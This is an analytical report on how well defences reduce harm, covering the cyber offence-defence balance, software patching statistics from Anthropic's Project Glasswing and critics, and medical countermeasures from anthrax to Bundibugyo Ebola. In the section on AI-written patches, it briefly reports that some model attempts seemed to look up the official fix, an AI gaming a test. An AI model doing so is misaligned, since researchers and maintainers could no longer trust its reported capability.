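Attackers study defences and change their methods, so a test on last year's attacks can overstate how well a defence will work next year. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" reports an experiment in which a detector filtered out the articles it could recognise from the output of Grover, a model that writes fake news. The remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them.

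*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) gives a formula for how well a defence holds up when attackers invest in AI, which both strengthens their attacks and makes the existing defence less effective. Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time with no AI on either side, and a new defence cuts that to 9%. If attackers then double the strength of their attacks and remove two thirds of the defence's effectiveness, the formula gives a success rate of 33%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how a defence's early benefit could shrink without disappearing.

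More defence can also provoke more attack, at least for a while. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models attackers who respond to rising defence spending by trying harder, until the defence is so strong that trying harder is no longer profitable. If spending rises far enough beyond that, they give up. The model applies to attackers who want a profit, but a terrorist group might keep going.

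Cost matters most when the attacker's weapon is cheap and the defender's target is expensive. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes militaries seeking to use low-cost drones against tanks, air defences and aircraft carriers that cost orders of magnitude more. But high spending on defence doesn't prove that offence is winning, because a large market for security products can make protection cheaper for each buyer.

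Some defensive work also helps attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that detect software vulnerabilities, which attackers can use to find targets. A published detection system can help attackers train a model to evade it. Whether to build such a tool depends partly on whether defenders can use it first and act on what it finds.

### Attackers need only one success

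*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that offence has the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defence does. The best-known argument for offence is that attackers can keep trying until something works.

If a defence blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it blocks all of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the defence blocks 99.9% of attempts, that chance falls to about 9.5%.

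How bad this is depends on how much harm one successful attempt does. If each success locks the files of one clinic, the defence has prevented 99% of the expected harm, so r is 0.99. If a single success causes all the harm, as it might with a pathogen that spreads by itself, the defence has reduced a near-certain disaster to a 63% chance of one, so r is 0.37.

Defenders can respond by adding layers, because an attacker usually has to get past all of them. *Defense in Depth* (2019) gives the chance of at least one breach in N attempts as 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ, where n is the number of layers and p is the probability that an attempt gets through each one. Two layers that each stop 90% of attempts together stop 99%, and a third raises that to 99.9%. Over 100 attempts, the third layer lowers the chance of a breach from 63% to about 10%. But cheap AI agents could make it easy for an attacker to try ten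 times as often, which would bring the chance back to 63%.

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. Trying the same exploit 100 times on a patched computer produces 100 failures, and failed attacks can reveal the attacker's tools. Layers of defence are not always independent either. The Heartbleed flaw let attackers read other users' private information from web servers, with few further defences in the way.

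### Defenders must cover everything

Attackers can choose the hospital with the weakest security and decide whether to steal its data or shut it down, so defenders have to protect every hospital against both. Physical sites have a similar problem, since a drone can approach an oil facility from many directions.

This can make partial coverage much less valuable than the multiplication suggests. Suppose 60 of 100 clinics have a perfect defence, and a gang has time to attack ten. The defence prevents about 60% of the harm if the gang picks clinics at random, but none if it can see which clinics are unprotected and attacks ten of those. France's Maginot Line, which did not extend along the Belgian border, had the same weakness in 1940.

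Defenders also have some advantages. They design the systems that attackers have to get through, so they can reduce what they have to defend by keeping backups offline, using paper ballots or disconnecting dangerous equipment from the internet.

Defenders can also share information. In Bono's model, if defenders can use everything they learn from an attack on one system to detect attacks on all the others, adding more systems gives the attacker no extra advantage. Without any sharing, in the paper's benchmark case, each system's protection shrinks towards zero as the number of systems grows. Bono argues, without a formal derivation, that firms will share too little because much of the benefit goes to others.

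### Attackers choose the time

Against a patient attacker, a defence's worst day matters more than its average. The attacker can wait for a cold week to attack a power grid, or strike just after someone publishes a new flaw. If a defence works on 95% of days, an attacker who strikes at random faces it 95% of the time, but one who can see when it is down may never face it.

Some attackers have deadlines. A cyberattack that supports an invasion has to work on a particular day, so a defence that delays it by a week may be as good as one that stops it. Lohn mentions a suggestion that Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine in 2022 were limited because the attackers had too little time to prepare. Delay would be less effective against a terrorist group with no deadline.

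### Defence needs institutions

A small criminal group can adopt a new tool the day it appears, while a hospital may need a budget, a contract, a test and permission to restart its computers before it can install a defence. Some of that caution is sensible, because updates can cause failures. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers across many industries and grounded flights.

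*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) summarises Rebecca Slayton's argument that the balance between cyber offence and defence depends on the cost of creating and managing organisational capability, which differs between actors. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) suggests that shortcomings in engineering, deployment, maintenance and adoption, as well as a shortage of research, may hold defence back in many areas. If so, funding the invention of countermeasures may raise r less than funding their installation.

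Attackers sometimes need institutions too. State hackers have lawyers and commanders, and the ransomware group Conti advertised jobs that required considerable knowledge and training. AI could reduce the need for skilled staff on both sides. It is less likely to remove the need for approval, which burdens defenders more, or to give defenders the kind of authority over hospitals that NHS Digital lacked before WannaCry.

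### Has the balance always been stable?

Some people doubt that new technology changes the balance much. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have not overwhelmed the internet. Death rates in war swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend. Gene sequencing has become far cheaper, with no visible rise in biological attacks. On this view, anyone who predicts that AI will be different needs strong evidence.

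But these figures are a poor measure of the balance. Deaths in war depend on how often states fight and how many people they are willing to lose. Machine guns and barbed wire strongly favoured defenders in the First World War, and millions still died. Losses on the internet are also low partly because people avoid putting valuable things where they can't protect them. Better encryption shifted the balance a long way towards defence by making online shopping reasonably safe, and online shopping then grew.

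Even a stable average would be only limited reassurance, because pandemic deaths could rise a thousandfold for ten years and then return to normal, and the long-run trend would still look flat. The historical record also comes only from societies that survived.

The historical argument is more persuasive for familiar threats that change slowly. Attackers also have to defend themselves, and people spend more on security when losses rise. Those pressures give some reason to expect recovery after a bad year for ransomware, but little basis for estimating how much damage a new capability could do before recovery begins.

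### Is the concept too vague?

The other objection is that there is no single offence-defence balance. Lohn notes that people use the term for the likelihood of conflict, the cost of attack and defence, the damage done, or the power to coerce, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable.

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann answer similar criticism in military theory by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this too narrow because it treats success as all or nothing. They suggest asking either what ratio of investment would give the attacker a certain degree of success, or how well the attacker would do at a certain ratio. Both answers can change as spending rises, so a single number for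 a whole field would be misleading.

An essay in The Course Correct shows how a defence against one threat can worsen another. In its hypothetical example, a country builds impenetrable walls against its neighbours. One neighbour has a stockpile of contagious biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls protect the country from invasion, but they also remove that fear and so make a biological attack more likely.

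This is a good objection to claims such as "AI favours defence", but we can still estimate r for a specific case, such as how much a particular patch would reduce the harm from criminals who use a particular exploit against hospitals over the next year. The walls show that we also need to estimate what the same attackers, or others, would do instead. If a defence removes 80% of the harm from one kind of attack but half of the prevented harm returns through another, its r for society as a whole is 0.4.

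## Finding, fixing and installing software patches

A software patch protects a computer only once the computer's owner installs it. Before that, somebody has to find the flaw and report it to the program's maintainers, who have to confirm it, write a fix and release it. In 2026 AI made finding flaws much easier, but confirming, fixing and installing still depend mostly on people. So how much patching raises r, the share of harm removed, increasingly depends on those later steps.

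### How a patch can help attackers

Zero-days are the worst case for defenders, because attackers are already using the flaw and there is no patch to install. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research in which such flaws stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 days after detection.

Releasing a patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old and new code to work out where the flaw was. Atkinson warns in *Security Stagflation* that AI can identify the differences faster than a security team can deploy the patch. Announcing a flaw alerts attackers too, and a 2012 study that Mosk cites found that attacks can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure.

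A patch can therefore raise the total harm for a while. Suppose that 100 computers share a secret flaw, and attackers have a 2% chance of breaking into each of them this month. The expected number of break-ins is 2. Now the maintainers release a patch, and the chance rises to 10% for any computer without it. If 65 owners install it at once, attackers can expect to break into 3.5 of the other 35 computers, so r for that month is −0.75. The patch does better than silence only if more than 80 owners install it. (These numbers are illustrative.)

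Keeping a flaw secret is also dangerous, because attackers may find it themselves, and then no owner has any protection. The software industry usually compromises by delaying publication. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the AI company's search for flaws in important software, describes the convention. The finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if the patch comes sooner. This gives owners time to update, though a skilled attacker can study the patch from the day of its release.

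### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026. It gave a small group of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public so that these organisations could search their own code before attackers had anything comparable. On 2 June it extended access to roughly 150 more organisations.

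Anthropic also used its models to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. One of the flaws it found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. That flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to a bank.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for this open-source work on a dashboard. By 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws.

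The 5,087 reports and the findings that outside firms confirmed only partly overlap, so the totals aren't stages of a single queue. Outside firms had reviewed only 1,862 of the reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings, and these reports may include false alarms. More than 4,000 of the findings that the firms confirmed don't appear among the reports. Some of those will be flaws that were already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report many real ones.

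Different questions therefore need different denominators.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the models' output have outside firms checked? | 6,376 / 37,966 | 17% |
| How often did the firms find that a candidate was real? | 6,009 / 6,376 | 94% |
| How many of the reported flaws have maintainers patched? | 629 / 5,087 | 12% |
| How many of all the candidates have maintainers patched? | 629 / 37,966 | 1.7% |

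The 94% is good evidence that the models find real flaws, but it may not hold for the unchecked candidates, because Anthropic checks the most serious-looking ones first. The 94% also includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The 12% is the best guide to how maintainers are coping, although it includes recent reports that they have had little time to deal with. The 1.7% covers the whole process, including Anthropic's own delays, so it isn't a fair measure of maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

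None of these percentages is r. Patching a flaw that no attacker would ever have found prevents no harm, while patching a single flaw present in every web browser could prevent a great deal. Anthropic also warns that a patch to the original project ("upstream") may not have reached many users.

In its progress report of 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity and that maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The 12% in November covers flaws of every severity, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that the backlog remained after five more months, while the models' total had grown from 23,019 candidates to 37,966.

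Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May. Most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle security reports were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this early average could be too low if it leaves out flaws that are still unpatched.

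### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

The most critical account of these results is Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026; original spelling). He counts only 217 fixes.

 The figure comes from the same project and the same date as Anthropic's 629.

Garrity counted entries in Anthropic's public ledger, a list in which each finding first appears only as a hash, a string of characters that commits Anthropic to the details without revealing them. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks them down as follows:

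- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn
- 193 that it had not yet reported
- 4,866 that it had reported but that did not appear as fixed
- 217 that appeared as fixed.

The last two groups add up to 5,083, almost the same as the dashboard's 5,087 reports. The two sources therefore have nearly the same count of flaws reported to maintainers, but different counts of flaws patched. The patch counts probably differ because Anthropic reveals a finding's project and identifier only when its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. If the public entry doesn't show the patch until then, about 400 patched flaws would not yet appear as patched. Neither organisation confirms this explanation.

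The figure of 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have patched, and 217 is the better measure of how many of those patches an outsider can check. Garrity's records also suggest that the ledger is incomplete. VulnCheck also searched security advisories and code changes, and found 442 CVEs (entries in the international catalogue of software flaws) that it could attribute to Anthropic.

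Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that turned out to describe the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. That doesn't fit Garrity's view that the duplicates are a sign of findings waiting so long that somebody else fixes them first. VulnCheck has stronger evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Results from one project aren't enough to overturn the 94% figure, which covers findings that outside firms had checked, but they show how much work unchecked reports can create for maintainers.

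Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. Garrity thinks this suggests that the findings are less dangerous than Anthropic implied. It could also mean that defenders found the flaws before attackers did. Attackers exploit only about 1% of all published flaws within three months, which would be about four out of 442, so two cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

### Did the model make large companies safer?

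Mosk offers a better test because the study compares companies that had the model with companies that didn't. It covers 13 Glasswing firms and 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. None of the Chinese firms could join Glasswing because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models since September 2025.

The study measures how much disclosures changed at the Glasswing firms after they gained access, then subtracts the change at the Chinese firms over the same months. This removes permanent differences between the groups, such as size, and any change that affected both equally. The method assumes that, without access, disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate. Mosk found no significant difference between the groups' earlier trends, and no effect when repeating the analysis with a false launch date a year earlier.

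The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. Flaws that could do unusually serious damage rose about two and a half times, so the increase did not consist of trivial bugs. Flaws that the Glasswing firms' own security teams found and published rose from about 4 per firm each month before the launch to 32 afterwards.

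The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. They also have their own AI models, so the result measures the effect of this model compared with weaker ones rather than with no AI. Mosk also used 26 large non-Chinese firms, but only until May, because some may have gained access to the model in June. That comparison gives an increase of about 40%, with more uncertainty. Part of the difference between the two estimates may come from the shorter period, since the main comparison also shows smaller increases in the first two months.

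The extra discoveries did not slow down the fixing of reported flaws. Mosk looked at flaws passed on to vendors by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys findings from independent researchers. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still released fixes a median of one day after publication.

This evidence needn't conflict with Anthropic's dashboard, which shows overloaded maintainers, because the two cover different people. The Glasswing firms are mostly large companies that pay staff to fix their own code, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Mosk's data also leave out undisclosed flaws. Anthropic's partners said they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, so the companies may have a large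 internal backlog.

### A smaller share exploited, but the same number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

Both can be true because the total number of disclosed flaws grew. Suppose a company discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit two. If it later discloses 300 and attackers still exploit two, the exploited share falls from 2% to 0.67%, but customers face as many exploited flaws as before. Mosk attributes the fall to this kind of dilution and calls it "suggestive rather than established". Over three months, the fall relative to the Chinese firms was not statistically significant.

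The result is still encouraging in one respect, because Mosk found no evidence that publishing many more flaws gave attackers many more ways in. With the large non-Chinese firms as the comparison, researchers published demonstration exploits roughly in proportion to the extra disclosures, but attackers did not make corresponding use of them.

The number of successful attacks matters more for r, though, than the share of flaws that attackers use. If the model let defenders remove flaws that attackers were about to exploit, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but it had not fallen by September. Attackers had probably prepared most of that period's zero-days before the launch, so a benefit could take longer to appear. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but they are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

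Some of the benefit may have gone to other companies. Independent researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They seem to have moved to code where they faced less competition from the model, although part of the decline may continue an earlier trend.

Mosk has no data on whether customers installed any of the fixes. The study can therefore show that companies produced more patches, but not that the computers running their software became safer.

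### Can AI write the patches as well?

If people can't write fixes fast enough, AI could write them. Atkinson describes a 2025 competition with promising results. Seven automated systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per completed task. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11 of them.

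A harder test gave worse results. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious flaws in programs such as Google Chrome and the Linux kernel. The flaws were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training, and each fix required changes in several places. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made a total of 6,480 attempts to fix them. The researchers varied the instructions and sometimes supplied wrong information, as a hurried developer might. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official patch.

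1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

- 26.0% fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but altered how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

The rate of clean fixes rose to 31% with carefully checked guidance and fell to 15% with wrong information about the cause or the remedy.

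Each attempt cost between two and three dollars. If every attempt had a 26% chance of success, a maintainer would need about four tries, or around $10, to get one clean patch. Recognising which of the four is clean is harder than generating them. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known route to a dangerous piece of code but left the code in place, so an attacker who found another route could still use it.

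The researchers picked difficult flaws, so the 26% doesn't apply to routine bugs, and success varied widely among the six. They also used mostly default settings and capped the cost of each attempt, which 1Password acknowledges may have held the models back. The two models did much of the grading, each checking its own patches and the other's, and people reviewed disagreements. Newer models and better automatic tests could improve the results considerably, but even perfect patches would still need to be installed.

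### How long owners take to install a fix

The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual data breach study covers November 2024 to October 2025, before Glasswing. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, and for the first time this was more common than using stolen passwords and other credentials (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, Verizon, 2026).

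The study looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43.

These organisations had more to patch, which may explain most of the decline. The median number of catalogued flaws that an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) presents the security company Qualys's analysis of more than a billion patching records that it supplied to Verizon. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as a separate instance, and the number of instances grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Organisations closed more instances than ever before,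 but 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. Around 9% had no prospect of being closed soon.

Abbasi also gives a median of 9 days from detecting an instance to closing it, which seems to contradict Verizon's 43. The two figures probably measure different things. A hospital that patches most of its computers in the first week and the last one in the seventh has a short median per machine, but needs seven weeks to fix the flaw completely. Both figures matter, because a single forgotten server may be all that an attacker needs. (Qualys sells software that automates patching, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that manual patching can't keep up.)

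*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports an even longer median time to patch known exploited flaws, at 87 days. Different samples and definitions can easily produce gaps this large, so a policymaker estimating r should ask which organisations a figure covers and when the count of days begins.

Organisations don't need to install every patch with the same urgency. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, find that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws. According to an analysis that Atkinson cites, only about 7% of the flaws published in 2026 were on CISA's list or had more than a 10% predicted chance of exploitation. A hospital that patches those first could prevent much more than 7% of the harm. But this only works for flaws already recognised as dangerous, and it can't help the first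 victims of a zero-day.

### What "minus seven days" means

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the time from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the average for 2025 was −7 days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives averages of 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024.

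The figure is consistent with some patches still arriving in time. It covers only flaws that attackers exploited, a small minority of the total. It is also a mean, so a few long-running zero-days can pull it down. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, a second 10 days after and a third 29 days after, the mean is −7 days, even though the patch came first in two of the three cases.

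The figure also refers to the first attack, not the typical one. In 2025, at least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software through a flaw that had no patch, and at least three more did so after Microsoft released one. The patch came too late for the first victims but could still protect everyone the later groups targeted.

Mandiant's −7 days and Verizon's 43 days can't be combined to show that organisations are exposed for 50 days, because Verizon counts from when an organisation detects the flaw on its systems, Mandiant counts from when the vendor releases the patch, and the two companies study different sets of flaws. Together, the figures do show that some harm happens before any patch exists and some happens because owners haven't installed one. Faster discovery can reduce the first kind of harm, but only faster installation or some other protection can reduce the second.

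WannaCry belonged almost entirely to the latter group. Microsoft released its patch 59 days before the attack, so an NHS trust that started at once and took 43 days would have finished 16 days before the attack. A better tool for finding flaws would not have helped the trusts, because Microsoft had already released a fix for this one. The US National Security Agency had built its exploit before the patch existed, so anyone it used the exploit against in that period faced a zero-day. The same patch could therefore have an r close to 1 for a well-run hospital in May 2017 and 0 for those earlier targets.

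### Devices that never get a fix

Some owners can't install a patch because nobody makes one for their device. This can happen with the wolfSSL flaw. After the library's maintainers fix their code, each company that built it into a product has to release its own update, which owners then have to install. If the company has closed or stopped supporting the product, people who own the product get no update, but the dashboard would still show the flaw as patched.

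Statistics on zero-days can also miss attacks on old equipment. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) gives a definition for Mandiant's data that excludes technology that has reached the end of its life. An attack on an unsupported router may not count as a zero-day, even though the router's owner, like the victim of a zero-day, has no patch.

Routers and cameras may remain useful to attackers for a long time. Mosk reports that most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in such devices, and that the first evidence of an attack appears a median of 175 days after the flaw is published. Some of that delay may reflect slow detection, but it suggests that attackers can still find plenty of vulnerable devices half a year after publication.

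Owners of such devices can instead disconnect them, replace them, or put them behind a firewall so that attackers can't reach the faulty part. These measures can work well for a hospital scanner that doesn't need the internet, but they are less useful for a home router, which has to be online to do its job and whose owner may never hear about the flaw.

### What a patch can't recover

A patch does not undo an attack that has already succeeded, even if it reaches every device. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a program that spies install on network equipment, where it routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up. In some cases intruders stayed for nearly 400 days. An owner who patches the original flaw stops others from getting in the same way, but still has to find and remove the intruder. Nobody can make the intruder delete files they have already copied.

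Encryption normally limits this loss, because a thief can't read the stolen files without the key. But encryption can weaken with time. Much of the public-key cryptography that protects internet traffic relies on mathematical problems that are too large for today's computers to solve, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve them. An attacker can record encrypted messages now, store them cheaply, and read them once such a machine exists. Security experts call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

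The countermeasure is post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that experts believe are hard for quantum computers too. The US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Switching to these standards can only partly reverse the danger. Once systems stop accepting an old type of signature, a forger can no longer use it against them, but messages already recorded under the old encryption stay readable even after every system has switched.

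When NIST published the standards, it urged organisations to start switching as soon as possible. In December 2026 the move was still unfinished.

The switch also brings ordinary software problems. Anthropic's list of flaws includes a memory error in the ML-DSA code of libgcrypt, a common encryption library. Maintainers can patch such an error, but they can't protect data already sent under the old encryption.

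The switch is more urgent when data must stay secret for longer. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for this. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years until an organisation finishes switching, and z the years until somebody can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose that a clinic's records must stay secret for 10 years and that the old encryption will fail in 15. The clinic has five years to switch, because anything an attacker copies before then will no longer need to be secret when the encryption fails. If the switch takes eight years, the records the clinic sends in the last three are exposed. If the records must stay secret for 20 years, whatever an attacker copied during the past five years is already exposed, and so is everything the clinic sends until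 it switches.

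## Developing medical countermeasures in time

A finished software patch costs almost nothing to copy, and many computers install it automatically. Medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests) take more work, because somebody has to detect the disease, design a product, test it in people, manufacture it and get it to everyone who needs it. A contagious disease keeps spreading during this work, so r, the share of harm removed, depends heavily on how many of these steps people finished before the outbreak.

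Biological threats fall roughly into three groups by how prepared developers are to make countermeasures. Developers have a head start on a known virus family if they have a vaccine platform, a reusable technology that they adapt by inserting genetic instructions for the new target.

| | Known agent, stockpiled treatment | Known virus family, vaccine platforms | Unfamiliar agent |
|---|---|---|---|
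| Example | Anthrax in 2001 | COVID-19, Bundibugyo Ebola | HIV in 1981 |
| Detection | Tests exist, but doctors may not expect the disease | Laboratories can adapt related tests | Doctors may see only an unexplained pattern of illness |
| Design | Finished | Days to weeks | Years, possibly decades |
| Testing | Mostly finished | Months | Years |
| Manufacture | Finished, up to the size of the stockpile | Weeks, if a factory is ready | May need a new process |
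| Delivery | Days | Weeks to months | Weeks to months, once a product exists |

### What a delay costs

If cases double every T days, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t days. Over 100 days, unchecked cases grow about 20,000-fold if they double every 7 days and about 27-fold if they double every 21 days.

Thirty doublings turn one case into about a billion. That takes 210 days if cases double every 7 days and 630 days if they double every 21 days. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days. A vaccine developed at that speed would arrive far too late for the faster disease but could still prevent most of the harm from the slower one.

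A vaccine that takes 100 days to develop might be in time for both diseases, but only if somebody notices the faster-spreading one early. If vaccinating enough people takes another 60 days, developers would have to start by day 50, when there would be only about 140 cases, for vaccination to finish by day 210.

Real epidemics rarely double at a constant rate for this long, because people avoid one another, health workers isolate the sick, and survivors often become immune. The calculation is only a guide to what happens if nobody does anything.

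### Anthrax: the drugs were ready

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died.

Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so delay in responding to the 2001 anthrax letters could harm only the people already exposed. Nobody had to design, test or manufacture a treatment, because common antibiotics worked and the government had a stockpile. Health officials advised about 10,000 people to take the antibiotics for 60 days, and nobody who took them is known to have developed the disease afterwards.

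The failures were in detection and delivery. An aide opened one of the letters in a Senate office on 15 October, and the staff there quickly received antibiotics. The letter had already passed through the Brentwood mail centre in Washington, but the workers there got no antibiotics until 21 October because officials had assumed that sealed envelopes wouldn't leak spores. Two of the workers died. Fewer than half of the people who received the drugs reported completing the course.

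The drugs already existed, so AI could not have shortened their design or testing, but it might have helped officials work out sooner who was at risk. For threats like this one and smallpox, for which governments keep vaccines, r depends mainly on how quickly someone recognises the attack.

The 2001 anthrax letters also bear on whether defensive work can help attackers. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army biodefence laboratory. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

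### COVID-19: two days of design, ten months of everything else

COVID-19 was a new disease, but it came from a family of viruses that researchers had studied since the SARS outbreak of 2003. The main dates in 2020 were:

| Event | Date | Days since sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 January | 0 |
| First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March | 65 |
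| Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech begin large efficacy trials | 27 July | 198 |
| UK regulator authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2 December | 326 |

Moderna designed its vaccine in 36 hours, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Even designing it instantly would therefore have shortened the 326 days by less than 1%.

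The first COVID-19 vaccine took much less time to develop than the previous record holder, the mumps vaccine, which took about four years. Even so, the world had recorded about 1.5 million COVID-19 deaths by 2 December 2020.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented 19.8 million of the 31.4 million deaths that would have occurred without them in the year after vaccination began, so r for that year was about 0.63. It would be lower over the whole pandemic, which includes deaths from before vaccines were available. It was also lower in poor countries, which received doses later.

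The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat being identified. A vaccine counts as ready when a regulator has authorised it for emergency use and manufacturers are prepared to produce it at scale, so the 100 days don't include the time needed to vaccinate people.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) found the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for its priority diseases had moved to a later stage of trials since the previous assessment. Research funding for those diseases, excluding COVID-19 and two newly added viruses, fell by 29% in 2024. H5N1 bird flu received about $50 million, similar to what SARS and MERS had received before the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2025 the US government,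 which was the largest funder for most of the diseases, ended 22 projects on mRNA, the technology used in Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine.

Money would not remove every obstacle. In 2020, 128 days passed between the start of the large trials and the first authorisation, which is longer than the 100-day target for the entire process. Meeting that target would therefore require either a much faster efficacy trial or authorisation without one. Regulators can sometimes rely on immune responses that earlier research has linked to protection, as they do when manufacturers update a flu vaccine. This is reasonable for a close relative of a well-studied virus, but riskier for other pathogens.

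### Bundibugyo Ebola: a live test

Bundibugyo virus is one of four viruses known to cause Ebola disease in people, according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026). Scientists identified it in 2007. It had caused only two outbreaks before 2026, so researchers had concentrated on Zaire ebolavirus, a more common relative that now has an effective vaccine, Ervebo.

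The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak on 15 May 2026, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 17 May, which is day 0 for the 100 Days Mission. The virus had no approved vaccine or treatment, but developers had platforms and a decade of research on related viruses, so this was close to a fair test of the second level of readiness.

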